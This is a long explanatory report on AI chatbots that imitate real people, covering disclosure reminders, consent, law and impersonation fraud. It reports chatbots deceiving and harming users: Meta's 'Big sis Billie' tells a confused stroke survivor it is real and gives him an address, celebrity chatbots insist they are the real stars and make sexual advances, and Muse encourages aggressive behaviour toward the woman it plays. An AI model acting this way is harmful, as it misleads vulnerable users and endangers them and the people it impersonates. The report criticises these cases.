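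Stand-ins may also help users practise talking to people. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 18% used AI companions to practise social interactions. A shy fan who rehearses a conversation with a copy of a favourite actor may find their next conversation with a real person easier. But Lopez and Taylor found that fans also used the chatbots to avoid people, and the same fan might use them for both purposes.

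### Do reminders help?

New York requires companion chatbots to give users a reminder every three hours, which must also state that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion" (Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*). Lawmakers hoped this would keep people from becoming too dependent.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, disputed this in an opinion paper in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their argument. Most people in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a person, so they learn nothing new from the reminder. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't mock them, and confiding strengthens attachment. Being reminded that their one source of support isn't a person may also sadden lonely users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that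 in the most extreme cases the reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

They did not test this in an experiment, and parts of the argument are in tension. If users already know that a chatbot isn't human, being told again shouldn't make them confide more. A reminder can have an effect only if it brings back to mind something the user has set aside, and it might then prompt one person to confide and another to close the app and ring a friend. In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, an "AI-generated" label didn't make a chatbot less persuasive. That result fits the view that reminders do nothing, but the experiment measured opinions about policy, not attachment.

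A reminder that a stand-in is an AI could also tell users whether the real person can see their conversations. CarynAI's fans knew it was software, but some may have imagined that Marjorie was listening. She told Lorenz that she couldn't see conversations unless users shared them. A notice that "Caryn can't see this conversation" would have been sad to read, but it would have corrected that belief for any fans who held it.

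Laestadius wants researchers to work out when operators should pause reminders that a chatbot is artificial to protect a user's mental health. Pausing them during an emotional conversation might spare distress to a lonely person who already knows this, but it could be dangerous for someone who is beginning to believe that the chatbot is a real woman.

### The man who went to meet Big sis Billie

The Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes such a case. Thongbue Wongbandue, whose friends called him Bue, was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. He had never recovered his mental focus after a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

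In March 2025 Bue exchanged messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. Meta had launched "Billie" in 2023 as a supportive older sister with the face of the model Kendall Jenner. It deleted that character less than a year later but kept a variant on Messenger. By the time Bue messaged it, a stylised picture of another dark-haired woman had replaced Jenner's likeness, but the chatbot still opened with the same greeting.

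A line at the top of the chat read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. "AI" also appeared in small type under the chatbot's name, next to a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

The chatbot flirted with Bue, said it had feelings for him and suggested they meet. He told it that he had suffered a stroke and was confused, and repeatedly asked whether it was real. It answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a New York address and a door code.

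Bue's family tried to stop him, but he set off for the train station that evening. He fell near a car park, injuring his head and neck, and died on 28 March after three days on life support.

The chatbot no longer used Jenner's face, and nothing in Horwitz's account suggests that Bue thought he was talking to her. Meta said that the chatbot was not Jenner and did not claim to be her. The case is therefore evidence about an invented companion that had once used a celebrity's face, and can't show that a real person's likeness made the danger worse. The attachment was also not a long one, since the whole conversation was about a thousand words.

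Bue's case is strong evidence that a label can fail when the chatbot contradicts it. Meta's internal standards did not restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real people or from suggesting meetings. Bue's daughter Julie thought he probably would not have believed someone was waiting for him if the chatbot hadn't said it was real. Four months after his death, the chatbot was still suggesting meetings, including to a Reuters reporter.

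The conversation was so short that a reminder every three hours might never have appeared, but an honest answer to Bue's question would have come when he needed it.

### People with cognitive impairment, and children

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's objection that users already know they are talking to a chatbot doesn't apply to people who may forget or fail to understand what a chatbot is. Each notice could be new information to someone like Bue. But even if notices are frequent, someone who is confused may not connect them with messages that seem to come from a person. It would be safer to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or arranging to meet anyone. This restriction is even more important for a stand-in for a living person, because a fan could go looking for the real singer at a concert.

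Older people without impairment need a different kind of protection. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people who understand the technology can still find the conversations meaningful, and that similar amounts of use may reflect casual enjoyment in one person and reliance on a chatbot to manage distress in another. Treating them all as confused would insult them and take away something many of them chose.

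When Meta launched its chatbots with celebrities' faces, it compared them to actors playing roles. Fortune reported in 2023 that younger users might not grasp the difference between a character and the celebrity whose face it has, as the child psychiatrist Elizabeth Adams had found. A child could know that a character who looks exactly like Kendall Jenner is an AI and still think that its advice is Jenner's.

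Teenagers are more likely to understand what they are using, but De Freitas notes that their social sensitivity develops faster than their impulse control. In the 2025 survey, 72% had tried an AI companion and a third had chosen one over a real person for a serious conversation. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends letting users delete the chatbot's memories and leave without guilt, and keeping the chatbot from expressing jealousy or distress when they go. These limits would probably protect a teenager more than another notice that the chatbot is artificial. Meta was further from such limits, since its internal standards allowed romantic conversations with children until Reuters asked about the policy.

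### A year with a singer's stand-in

A long trial could show whether copying a real person adds to the risk. Researchers could recruit adults who already follow a particular singer and assign them at random to one of three groups:

- Some would get a stand-in with her name and voice.
- Some would get the same chatbot as an invented character with an equally pleasant voice.
- The rest would get only her usual posts and recordings.

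Half the people in each chatbot group would see regular reminders that they were talking to an AI.

Over a year, the researchers would track participants' loneliness, spending and time with friends. They would ask separately how participants felt about the chatbot and about the singer, since a fan might grow fonder of one and lose interest in the other. They would then shut down the chatbots, with plenty of notice, and follow everyone for several more months.

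If the singer's stand-in drew people away from their friends and the invented character didn't, that would support special limits on copies of real people. If both did so equally, general rules for companion chatbots would cover the problem. If neither group of users did worse than the fans who only had her posts, critics would have to show that the averages hide harm to a few people.

A trial with a few hundred participants could easily miss those few. Operators are better placed to find them, because they can see who talks for six hours a day or spends thousands of dollars in a week. Regulators could require operators to publish figures on such heavy use without naming anyone. A company that charges by the minute, as Forever Voices did, already has most of this data in its billing records.

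## What can happen to the person copied

Fans who spend months talking to a stand-in may then meet the real person, who took no part in those conversations. Fans have told Vanniall, an adult performer, that they "practiced" talking to her with chatbots. In autumn 2026 she posed as a fan and chatted with Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, while it played her at a convention. Cole reports that the conversation became sexually explicit and that the character said yes to every advance.

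At a real convention, a drunk fan kept hold of Vanniall after she turned him down and started to pull her towards the bathrooms. He let go only when she mentioned calling security, and she broke down in tears afterwards. She later tested whether Muse would discourage a user who behaved like him, and found that it encouraged the behaviour instead. In *Way more terrifying than I expected*, Cole (2026) reports getting the same result when she tried the test herself.

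The test deceived nobody. Muse is openly an AI, and the character was nominally a fictional version of Vanniall, although Cole found it indistinguishable from the real Vanniall. A clearer label wouldn't have helped her, because the risk to her comes from what a fan has rehearsed with the copy. Rehearsal may help a shy fan, but only if the copy reacts as the real person would, including by refusing.

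Two testers who went looking for a problem can't show how often ordinary fans have such chats, or whether the chats change how fans behave in person. But Vanniall also has a more immediate stake, because she earns her living from sexual content and Muse produced some in her name for free. In October she had complained to Wired that Meta profits from a sexually active AI while it restricts real adults. Muse included this complaint in its summary of her, shortly before it played her.

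Meta had already answered complaints of this kind. *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026) reports the company's view that an adult's private conversation with an AI differs from promoting sexual services on a social network. This is a reasonable reply when the AI plays an invented character, but when it plays Vanniall, the reply ignores her stake in the conversation. Muse's terms ban non-consensual intimate images and breaches of other people's privacy, but a written scene isn't an image, and Meta could argue that a made-up scene reveals nothing private about her.

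### Celebrities labelled as parodies

In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of Meta chatbots that copied celebrities. Many were labeled "parody", which Meta said made them acceptable. Users had built many of the chatbots, but a Meta product leader had made at least three, including two of Swift. Meta called these product testing. The product leader's chatbots, some of which were invented characters, had attracted more than 10 million interactions in total.

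In several weeks of tests, the chatbots often insisted that they were the real stars. They routinely made sexual advances and suggested meeting. One of the employee's Swift chatbots invited the tester to the singer's home in Nashville. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, head of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told Reuters that stalkers already threaten performers, and that a chatbot with a star's face and words could make obsessive fans more dangerous.

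Labeling the chatbot as artificial would reduce this danger if users believed the label, since fewer people would travel to Nashville to meet someone they knew was software. It would not fully protect the person copied, because fans also become attached to chatbots they know are artificial. One CarynAI user covered a wall with photos of Caryn Marjorie, a real woman he could have tried to find.

Labelling a chatbot as artificial doesn't stop it from producing intimate pictures of the person it copies. When the tester asked for such images, the chatbots of adult stars produced photorealistic ones. Meta said that its tools shouldn't have done this, and shouldn't have made any pictures of the child celebrities whom users had also turned into chatbots. A representative of the actor Anne Hathaway said that she knew about intimate images of her from Meta and other AI platforms and was considering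 her response. Even if viewers know that such a picture is fake, Hathaway has no say over it. The OECD's *Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content Without Consent* (2025) classes the case as an incident with realised harm, because the chatbots used people's likenesses without permission.

A label may not fully protect a reputation either. The studies of John Carter's fake confession and of the Nancy Pelosi deepfake found that a video can hurt someone's standing even among viewers who doubt that it is real. Both studies tested damaging statements, so they don't show that a flirtatious copy of Swift changes what people think of her, but they suggest that labeling it "parody" may not prevent that.

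Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots shortly before Reuters published its story, including some that had the parody label.

### When an approved stand-in goes too far

Someone who agrees to a stand-in can set conditions but can't foresee every reply. Marjorie expected CarynAI to treat her fans much as she would. The Conversation reports that many users became sexually aggressive, and that the chatbot played along and also started explicit conversations itself. Marjorie found some chat logs too frightening to talk about. A friendlier replacement from BanterAI had the same problem. She said its replies disturbed her more than what the users wrote.

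Marjorie's complaint was about what she had consented to. The companies could argue that she had promoted a romantic companion and that explicit talk was a foreseeable part of the product. She could reply that agreeing to flirt is not agreeing to everything a stranger proposes. Because the word "romantic" could support either argument, a useful agreement would have listed what the chatbot must refuse and let her test it on hostile users before launch.

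*Everything to everyone, all at once*, a 2025 paper in *New Media & Society*, compares the chatbot CarynAI to *Rhythm 0*, which the artist Marina Abramović performed in Naples in 1974. For six hours she stood still and let visitors use any of 72 objects on her, including a rose, scissors, and a gun with a bullet. Visitors cut her clothes, and one pointed the gun at her. Abramović and Marjorie both chose to offer themselves to the public as objects, and the public decided what that would involve.

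The comparison is imperfect, since nobody could physically hurt Marjorie through a chatbot. But Abramović was in the room, saw what each visitor did, and knew when the performance would end. CarynAI talked to many people at once where Marjorie couldn't see, and she had no power to end the first company's version. Hook and Sassine (2026), in *He, her, they robot*, discuss her case as part of a wider problem of violence that technology makes easier. Calling it violence is easier to justify when the woman the software imitates has read the threats, though some people will still object because the target is software.

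Smaller departures from what someone approved can also cause trouble. When AI Mark gave the wrong account of Mark Sewards's vote on Universal Credit, a notice about possible errors could have made constituents more careful, but Sewards would still have had to find and correct the mistake. He could do so because he read every transcript, which would be impossible for a singer with 100,000 fans.

### How people react to the idea of a clone

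Researchers at the University of British Columbia and their colleagues wanted to know what worries people about being copied, before many people had stand-ins. Lee, Ma, Kim and Yoon (2023), in *Speculating on Risks of AI Clones to Selfhood and Relationships*, presented 20 people of various ages and backgrounds with eight invented scenarios and interviewed them about their reactions. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers group the risks under three names:

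- **Doppelgänger-phobia** is the fear that somebody will use a clone to exploit a person's identity or take that person's place.
- **Identity fragmentation** is the threat that copies pose to people's sense of being a single, unique self.
- **Living memories** are clones of people whom the user already knows. Such a clone may misrepresent the person, or the user may become too attached to it.

Disclosure helps most with the last of these, since a friend who knows that a clone is speaking can doubt what it says. It does little to ease the fear of being replaced, since an employer can still replace a presenter with a labelled clone.

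Twenty people's reactions to fictional scenarios can show what kinds of worry exist, but not how common they are. People who have a stand-in may also feel differently. Dara Ladjevardian put his in his email signature, but he runs the company that made it, which probably makes it easier for him to feel relaxed. Marjorie came to feel that hers was out of her control.

The same research group later studied clones that answer for people on social media. In interviews for *Social Media Clones* (2025), the group asked participants to weigh several trade-offs, including data privacy against a clone's accuracy. Someone who doesn't want a clone to misquote them will have to give its operator more private material, which the operator could leak or misuse.

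### Withdrawing consent, and what stays behind

In *Illusions of Control*, the lawyer Binker Cosen (2026) recalls arranging for her phone to ring during her own talk on deepfakes so that her digital replica could step in. She thinks many replicas are useful, but she worries that control over them gradually passes to the companies that host them.

Companies that make replicas of people are often careful at the start. They may ask customers to prove who they are, or to record themselves reading a consent statement aloud. But they may also ask for permission to use the recordings to improve their general models. A customer who later wants to withdraw that permission but keep the replica may have to either keep both or leave the service.

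How much a company can delete depends on how it built the stand-in. If the software searches a person's documents or places them in a prompt, the company can delete the documents. If it trained a separate model for that person, it can delete the model. But if it used the person's recordings to train a general voice model, their influence is spread across the model's internal numbers and remains after the person closes their account. Binker Cosen points out that customers have no way to check what was deleted. Someone who suspects that a company kept using her voice may need its internal records to prove it, and a court may dismiss the case before she gets them.

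Customers can usually download the audio and video a replica has produced, but they can't move the replica itself to another company. If the company hosting a voice clone raises its price, a podcaster who relies on the clone must pay more or build a new one elsewhere. The hosting company can also change what a replica may say, and its automatic filters sometimes block legitimate uses and miss forbidden ones.

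The company hosting the stand-in also holds its conversations. The article on CarynAI in The Conversation warns that companies store what users write to digital versions of people and feed it back into their models. The person copied has good reason to want access to the logs, which show what the stand-in is saying in her name. But fans may have confessed things there that they never meant her to read. A company could reduce the conflict by showing her only the stand-in's replies, although some replies would still reveal what a fan had confessed.

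Employees have less bargaining power than celebrities. A company could build a double of a sales manager from years of emails and training videos, and keep using it after she leaves. In New York and California, a contract clause about a worker's digital replica is unenforceable if it lets the replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person, it doesn't give a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the worker had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. All three conditions must be met, so a clause that spells out very broad uses might still be enforceable.

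In *Clones in the Machine*, Brooke (2025) proposes "dynamic consent", which people can revise as their circumstances change. The sales manager's permission could, for example, expire on her last day unless she renewed it. She would not have to ask a former employer for a favour, but she would still have to trust the company to switch the double off.

### What the law could give Vanniall

US states set most of the rules on commercial use of a person's identity. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that California bans taking someone's name or likeness for commercial advantage, with an exception for work that creates something entirely new. He doubted that Meta's celebrity chatbots would qualify, because they simply used the stars' images. If he is right, labeling such a chatbot as a parody or as artificial doesn't replace the person's permission.

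Newer state laws refer to "digital replicas". Binker Cosen notes that New York's definition covers a simulated voice or likeness so close to the original that an ordinary person couldn't readily tell them apart, and that California and Illinois also emphasise realism. Because the New York test compares the copy with the original, labelling a convincing clone as "AI" would probably not take it outside the definition. A chatbot that writes in someone's name and manner, without their voice or picture, probably isn't covered.

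This matters for Vanniall, who lives in New York, because much of the role-play was text. The table shows roughly what each kind of law could do for her, and includes the two proposals as their supporters put them forward in 2025.

| Law or proposal | What it covers | What it could give Vanniall |
|---|---|---|
| State publicity and privacy laws | Commercial use of a name or likeness without permission | Possibly a claim for damages, if a private chat with Muse counts as commercial use |
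| New York and California contract rules | Agreements that let a replica do a worker's job | Nothing, because she made no such agreement |
| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | Publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones | Removal of published images, but not of written scenes |
| NO FAKES Act (US bill, reintroduced in April 2025) | Highly realistic copies of a voice or visual likeness | A right to sue over a cloned voice or realistic video, but not over text |
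| Denmark's proposed copyright amendment (2025) | Realistic imitations of a person's face, body or voice shared with the public | Nothing, because it would apply only in Denmark and a private chat isn't public |
| Illinois biometric privacy law (2008) | Collecting face scans or voiceprints without written consent | Very little, because Muse can write as her without scanning anything |

Vanniall's legal position would be stronger if Muse spoke in a clone of her voice. The NO FAKES Act would then apply to the clone, and a biometric law might too if the company had extracted a voiceprint to make it. Most of these laws deal with how a copy looks or sounds, but Vanniall was troubled by how hers behaved.

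A right to sue is also less useful to people who can't afford to go to court. Crabtree-Ireland told Reuters that high-profile artists could bring claims under state law, but SAG-AFTRA has been pushing for a federal law that protects personas as well as voices and faces. Fenwick and Jurcys go further in Tech Policy Press, arguing that the law should treat unauthorised duplication as a form of identity theft. Such a law might cover the Muse role-play, since it wouldn't have to depend on how realistic the copy is, but it could also cover a lot of comedy.

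### Satire and private play

Suppose a comedian makes a chatbot that imitates a government minister and answers every question with embarrassing honesty. The joke works only if people recognise the minister, who would never consent. A law requiring consent for every copy would let powerful people block jokes about themselves. The NO FAKES Act and the Danish proposal both made exceptions for satire and parody for this reason.

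American courts have tried to distinguish such work from ordinary commercial copying. In 2001 California's Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act, because he had merely depicted the performers without adding significant creative elements. The comedian's minister has a good chance of passing that test, because the comedian invented the minister's absurd honesty. A chatbot that flirts with users as Taylor Swift has a much weaker case, because it makes no comment on her.

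Serious copies made without the person's approval are harder to judge. A newspaper might build a chatbot from the speeches of a politician who refuses all interviews, so that voters could question it. The chatbot would have obvious public value even though it isn't parody, but it could also attribute to the politician a policy they never proposed. The newspaper could avoid most of that risk, and lose little, by quoting the speeches directly instead of having a chatbot speak as the politician.

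Another objection is that people are free to imagine what they like in private. A fan who writes a romantic story about a singer in a private notebook does her no obvious wrong, and stopping him would take intolerable surveillance. Danaher and Nyholm would still require consent for private stand-ins, partly because they use so much personal data. That reason hardly applies to Muse, which could already play Vanniall using information from public sources.

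A better reason for restricting Muse is that Meta itself produces the sexual role-play about real people, can do so for thousands of fans, and can refuse. Refusing would not limit what fans write for themselves. A fan could still ask for a birthday poem in the style of a favourite footballer, which few footballers would mind.

People also make copies of themselves, which largely removes the question of consent. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) offers a framework for designing therapeutic chatbots that imitate their users. Someone who talks to such a chatbot about her worst moments is both the user and the person copied, so she would learn little from a label identifying it as an artificial copy. She would still need to know whether the company will delete the copy when she asks.

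## Whether labelled stand-ins make impersonation easier

Even a stand-in that treats its users and the person it copies well might harm other people by making that person easier to impersonate. For example, a singer's official AI copy might help fraudsters who use her name succeed more often than they would without it.

Labelled stand-ins could make impersonation easier in several ways. A stand-in gathers a person's voice, face and manner in one place, where someone could steal or imitate them. Clips can lose their labels when people repost them. Fans may also get used to hearing from an artificial version of that person, and a fraudster who poses as that version no longer has to pass as human.

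No study compares impersonation before and after official stand-ins became common. The evidence covers some of the steps by which stand-ins might make impersonation easier, but it covers them separately, and much of it concerns fraud that uses people's likenesses without their consent.

### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was its first to count losses to AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). People filed 22,364 complaints about these scams in 2025 and reported losing $893 million. Investment scams, some of which use AI-generated videos of celebrities or chief executives, accounted for $632 million of this. Romance scams with a likely AI element cost victims $19 million, about 2% of all reported romance-scam losses.

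The true figures are probably higher, because the FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise that AI was involved. The agency has no earlier count for comparison. It also doesn't report where fraudsters got the likenesses, so the figures don't show whether any came from official stand-ins.

Broader figures have the same limitation. The FTC told Congress in March 2026 that it had received more than a million reports of imposter fraud in 2025, with losses of over $3.5 billion, but these figures include scams that don't use AI. Axios' *4 romance scams to watch out for this V-Day* (2026) cites a finding by BioCatch, which sells fraud prevention, that 340 financial institutions saw 63% more attempted romance scams in 2025 than in 2024. Official stand-ins were spreading at the time, but tools for cloning anyone's voice were also improving.

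Researchers could separate these causes by comparing singers who release a stand-in with equally famous singers who don't. If monthly reports of fake accounts rose from 40 to 60 in the first group and from 40 to 55 in the second, the stand-ins would explain about 5 of the 20 extra reports. Platforms already hold the data. However, singers who release stand-ins may also be the ones whose fame is growing, which attracts fraudsters anyway.

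### Where fraudsters get a face and a voice

Fraudsters have impersonated real people without using official AI copies of them. Bureau of AI's *Scammer used AI deepfakes of 'General Hospital' star Steve Burton* describes a scam, begun in October 2024, in which someone used AI videos with the actor's face and voice to convince a woman in California that she and Burton were in love. She sent at least $81,304 and then sold her home for $350,000. Her family has sued to reverse the sale, and the buyers' lawyer disputes the claim that she was unable to enter into the contract. Patton (2026) reported in *Ioan Gruffudd Says 'Explicit and Disturbing' AI Scam Convinced Fan* that the actor warned fans about a similar scam in November 2026, after a fan came to believe that she was having an affair with him.

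Less famous people are targets too. Paganini (2026) reports in *AI Deepfakes Used to Impersonate OnlyFans Creators in New Scam* that fraudsters have made deepfakes of women who sell adult videos on OnlyFans. The fraudsters find fans on TikTok, chat with them on Snapchat, take payment for a live chat and then disappear. Malwarebytes (2026) says in *Scammers target OnlyFans users with deepfakes* that the criminals copy the material for their fake accounts from the real creators.

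Nothing in these accounts suggests that the fraudsters needed an official stand-in. An actor's television work already provides hours of clear footage, so a stand-in adds little that fraudsters could use.

A labelled stand-in may help impersonators much more if it represents an executive who rarely appears in public. Someone who stole the speeches, emails and meeting recordings used to build it would know how the executive sounds and how they ask a colleague for a favour, and the executive could not recall the material once copies had spread. Businesses told the FBI they lost $30 million in 2025 to AI-related scams in which criminals typically pose as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment, but the FBI doesn't say whether any of the criminals used material from a stand-in.

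### Labels that disappear

Labels matter for another kind of impersonation, in which nobody intends to steal anything. If a constituent recorded AI Mark misstating how Mark Sewards voted and posted the clip without the greeting that identifies the speaker as an AI, it would sound like Sewards was lying about his record.

Many technology companies support Content Credentials, a standard meant to keep labels attached to a file when it is shared. It adds data to an image or video showing which camera, software or AI system produced it. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, checked that it had this data, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the data. Only YouTube told viewers anything, with a notice reading "Altered or synthetic content" in a description they had to click to see.

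The news site Indicator found similar failures when it published 516 posts on five major platforms. In a second audit, it posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

People can remove the marks by accident. The Decoder found that saving a Sora video in the ordinary way, instead of using Sora's download button, removed its credentials. Visible marks are also easy to remove on purpose. NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* reports that a free online tool erased Sora's watermark in about four minutes. The security specialist Rachel Tobac told 404 Media that the credentials still work against less persistent users but won't stop dedicated ones.

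These tests used clips from general AI tools, not messages from stand-ins. They also predate the European labelling requirements that took effect in August 2026, so platforms may do better now.

A label on a profile is even easier to miss. In 2022 the TikTok account Unreal Margot posted deepfakes of the actor Margot Robbie. Its profile labelled it a parody, but many commenters seemed fooled, according to The Star's *This viral Margot Robbie deepfake is uncomfortably good, almost indistinguishable* (2022). The account had about 329,000 followers and averaged 5.5 million views per video, so most viewers probably never opened the profile.

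Better labels would help in cases like this, but they would do little against the man posing as Burton, who had no reason to label his videos.

### Posing as the official AI

Matthew Hiltzik, Brad Pitt's publicist, told AARP, an American organisation for older people, that fans should assume "any celebrity text or direct message is not real". This rule works because celebrities almost never write to fans. It works less well once a celebrity has an official AI that answers fans' messages, as some Instagram creators have had since 2024.

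Other warning signs become less reliable. AARP advises people to be suspicious of a supposed celebrity who messages frequently, tries to rush the relationship, or asks for money. A paid romantic stand-in may do all three with the celebrity's approval.

Posing as an AI also excuses flaws that might otherwise expose a fake. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Criminals* recommends asking an online contact for a quick video call or a live selfie with a particular gesture. This may catch someone who falsely claims to be a human singer, but the singer's "official AI" is supposed to be artificial, so failing the test would not expose the fraud. The AI label may not make a fraudster much less persuasive either. It made almost no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's policy chats, though people may be more careful with money.

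In the closest documented case, scammers copied a company's product rather than a person. Jungco (2026), in *Scammers Use Fake Gemini AI Chatbot for Crypto Scam*, describes a website that sold a bogus "Google Coin" using a chatbot that claimed to be Google's Gemini. The chatbot answered investors' questions, projected profits and pressed them to make payments they couldn't reverse. The scam depended on people knowing that Google has a real AI called Gemini. A fraudster could likewise imitate a singer's official chatbot and rely on fans knowing that the real one exists.

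It is still unclear whether fans become less suspicious of impersonators when they know an official stand-in exists. Researchers could tell half of a group of fans about a singer's official AI, invite everyone to chat with an unofficial one, and compare how many in each half accept. They would have to explain the deception afterwards and could not ask for real payments.

### Official channels and verified accounts

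Supporters of stand-ins can argue that an official one makes fakes easier to spot. The motivational speaker Tony Robbins has an official app that answers in his voice (Ofonagoro, *Tony Robbins Just Cloned Himself Into an AI App*). In July 2025 his companies sued two other companies in federal court for promoting AI replicas of him (Mealey's, *AI Chatbots Replicate Tony Robbins’ Protected Works, Motivational Speaker Says*, 2025). Mondaq reports that the complaint covered at least eleven subscription chatbots, with names such as "Talk to Tony Robbins".

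An official stand-in probably helps fans who know where to find it but could mislead those who have only heard of it. Someone who knows that Tony Robbins has one official app can reject the other eleven, but someone who knows only that he has "an AI" might assume that "Talk to Tony Robbins" is the real one.

Verification badges could direct people to the right account, but they don't guarantee that its content is genuine. In October 2026, days after news broke that the actor Mia Goth had filed for divorce, a verified Instagram account posted an AI image of her in a T-shirt that read "My Ex Is My Biggest Fan". Stern (2026) reported in *Mia Goth's Rep Slams Instagram Over Viral AI-Generated Photo* that some entertainment outlets treated it as her comment on the split. Goth doesn't use Instagram. Dupré (2026) found in *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*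 that accounts posting such images on X also tend to be verified, which lets them earn money when a post goes viral.

In July 2026 Meta announced "Facebook Verified", a badge for users who submit a short selfie video (Muir, 2026). The badge is meant to show that a real person holds the account. It wouldn't show that a singer had approved a chatbot, because the account holder could be a fraudster.

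### How to check a stand-in, and where the check fails

A user who gets a message from something that claims to be a singer's official AI could check it in five steps:

1. Leave the conversation and ignore any link, badge or certificate that came with it.
2. Find the singer's own website or long-standing account independently, for example through her record label.
3. Look for a current statement that names the stand-in, the company running it and its exact address, and open the stand-in from there.
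4. Compare what the message asks for with what the statement says the stand-in does. A chatbot that officially discusses music should not be asking for gift cards.
5. If any doubt remains, write to her management and don't pay or share anything before they reply.

People looking for an official website can end up on a fake one. The FBI has warned that criminals pose as its staff, using AI-generated videos and copied websites to defraud people who have often been victims before. A genuine website can also be out of date. Caryn Marjorie's original publicity for CarynAI would have led fans to the first company's version even after she had sold the rights to another company.

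OpenAI has a tool that checks uploaded images for its marks. At launch, it covered only content made with OpenAI's own tools. If the tool finds a mark, the user learns that the image is artificial, but not whether the person shown agreed to it. If it finds none, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed the marks.

The hardest problem is that people who have fallen in love with a fake may not want to check whether it is official. In the Burton case, the woman's daughter stopped a further transfer of $70,000. Relatives and banks may therefore need to be able to find an official list of stand-ins as easily as fans can.

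### "That was my AI"

An official stand-in could also help its owner deny something they really said. Legal scholars call the general problem the "liar's dividend". When people know that deepfakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Ching and colleagues describe a study of Twitter posts about the Russia-Ukraine war, in which the most common deepfake-related misinformation was the claim that real media were deepfakes.

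A chatbot gives a politician an easier way to deny a real recording. If a recording caught an MP promising a local company a contract, an MP without a stand-in would have to claim that somebody had forged it. An MP with one could say that the chatbot had made another mistake, which would be believable if it was already known for errors. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, a general warning about deepfakes made viewers less sure of guilt even when they saw the original recording, which suggests that such doubts can work.

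A digital signature on every reply would only partly solve this. It would prove that the chatbot had produced a sentence, but signatures can get lost in reposting, so a missing one would not prove that a sentence was fake. A complete log would be more useful, since a promise missing from it would probably not have come from the chatbot. But the MP's own supplier would hold the log, so an outside body would need to be able to inspect it without publishing constituents' private messages.

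### Laws against impersonation

A fraudster who presents a chatbot as "the singer's official AI" discloses that it is artificial and lies only about the singer's approval. Laws against impersonation can punish this lie.

The FTC's Impersonation Rule, in effect in the United States since April 2024, covers impersonation of governments and businesses. By mid-2026 the agency had brought twelve cases under it and recovered more than $70 million (Quartz, 2026), about 2% of what people reported losing to imposters in 2025 alone. In April 2026, for example, the FTC accused Innovative Partners of posing as the government and large insurers to sell health plans. A fake "official" chatbot might break the rule if it claimed a link to the company behind the real one. A private person whose voice a fraudster had cloned would probably have to rely on other laws.

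State law fills some of these gaps. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 overview by the American law firm Wiley, reports that more states are imposing civil and criminal liability for AI content that copies a person's identity. Older state publicity laws can also apply. New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey have separate laws on candidate impersonation or deceptive political media. Wiley advises companies to watch for fakes of their executives and to have a procedure for responding. An operator of stand-ins could do the same for the people it copies.

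Elsewhere, ordinary fraud law covers much of this. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to lie to gain money, whether the lie is "I am the singer" or "she approved this chatbot". The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to let people report illegal content, so a singer can ask for a fake to be removed without suing its maker.

These laws depend on finding the fraudster, who may be in another country under a false name. They also do nothing about a clip that was made honestly but has lost its label, because the person who reposted it may not have lied to anyone.

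## When people are owed the real person, and who answers for the stand-in

Sending a stand-in can be wrong even when it is official, labelled and free of fraud. Danaher and Nyholm's last condition is that nothing about the occasion calls for the real person. In their example, a busy spouse breaks this condition by leaving the evening chat to a stand-in. The partner loses the spouse's attention, and sending a proxy also suggests a lack of concern.

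Danaher and Nyholm accept that this suggestion could fade, drawing on the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, who argue that what an act symbolises depends on convention. Sending a stand-in might one day seem tolerable, or even respectful. Opinion could also harden against stand-ins, as it has against phones in classrooms, which many countries have proposed or considered banning.

Even if everyone came to think it polite to leave the evening chat to a stand-in, the absent partner would still not be paying attention. Someone who mentioned a worrying test result on Tuesday would wake up on Wednesday next to a partner who hadn't heard about it. A summary from the stand-in would help a little.

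What the stand-in replaces also matters. If someone's spouse works on a submarine and can't call home for two months, the stand-in doesn't replace time with the real person, and the partner at home may be glad of it.

### Bosses who send a double

Jeremy Allaire, who runs the digital currency company Circle, trained an AI agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. At first he used it to draft text. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he was so impressed that he opened it to his more than 1,000 employees. He wants them to talk to it before bringing something to him. Most of them would never have had a long conversation with Allaire, so they lose little, as long as he still sees the people who used to reach him.

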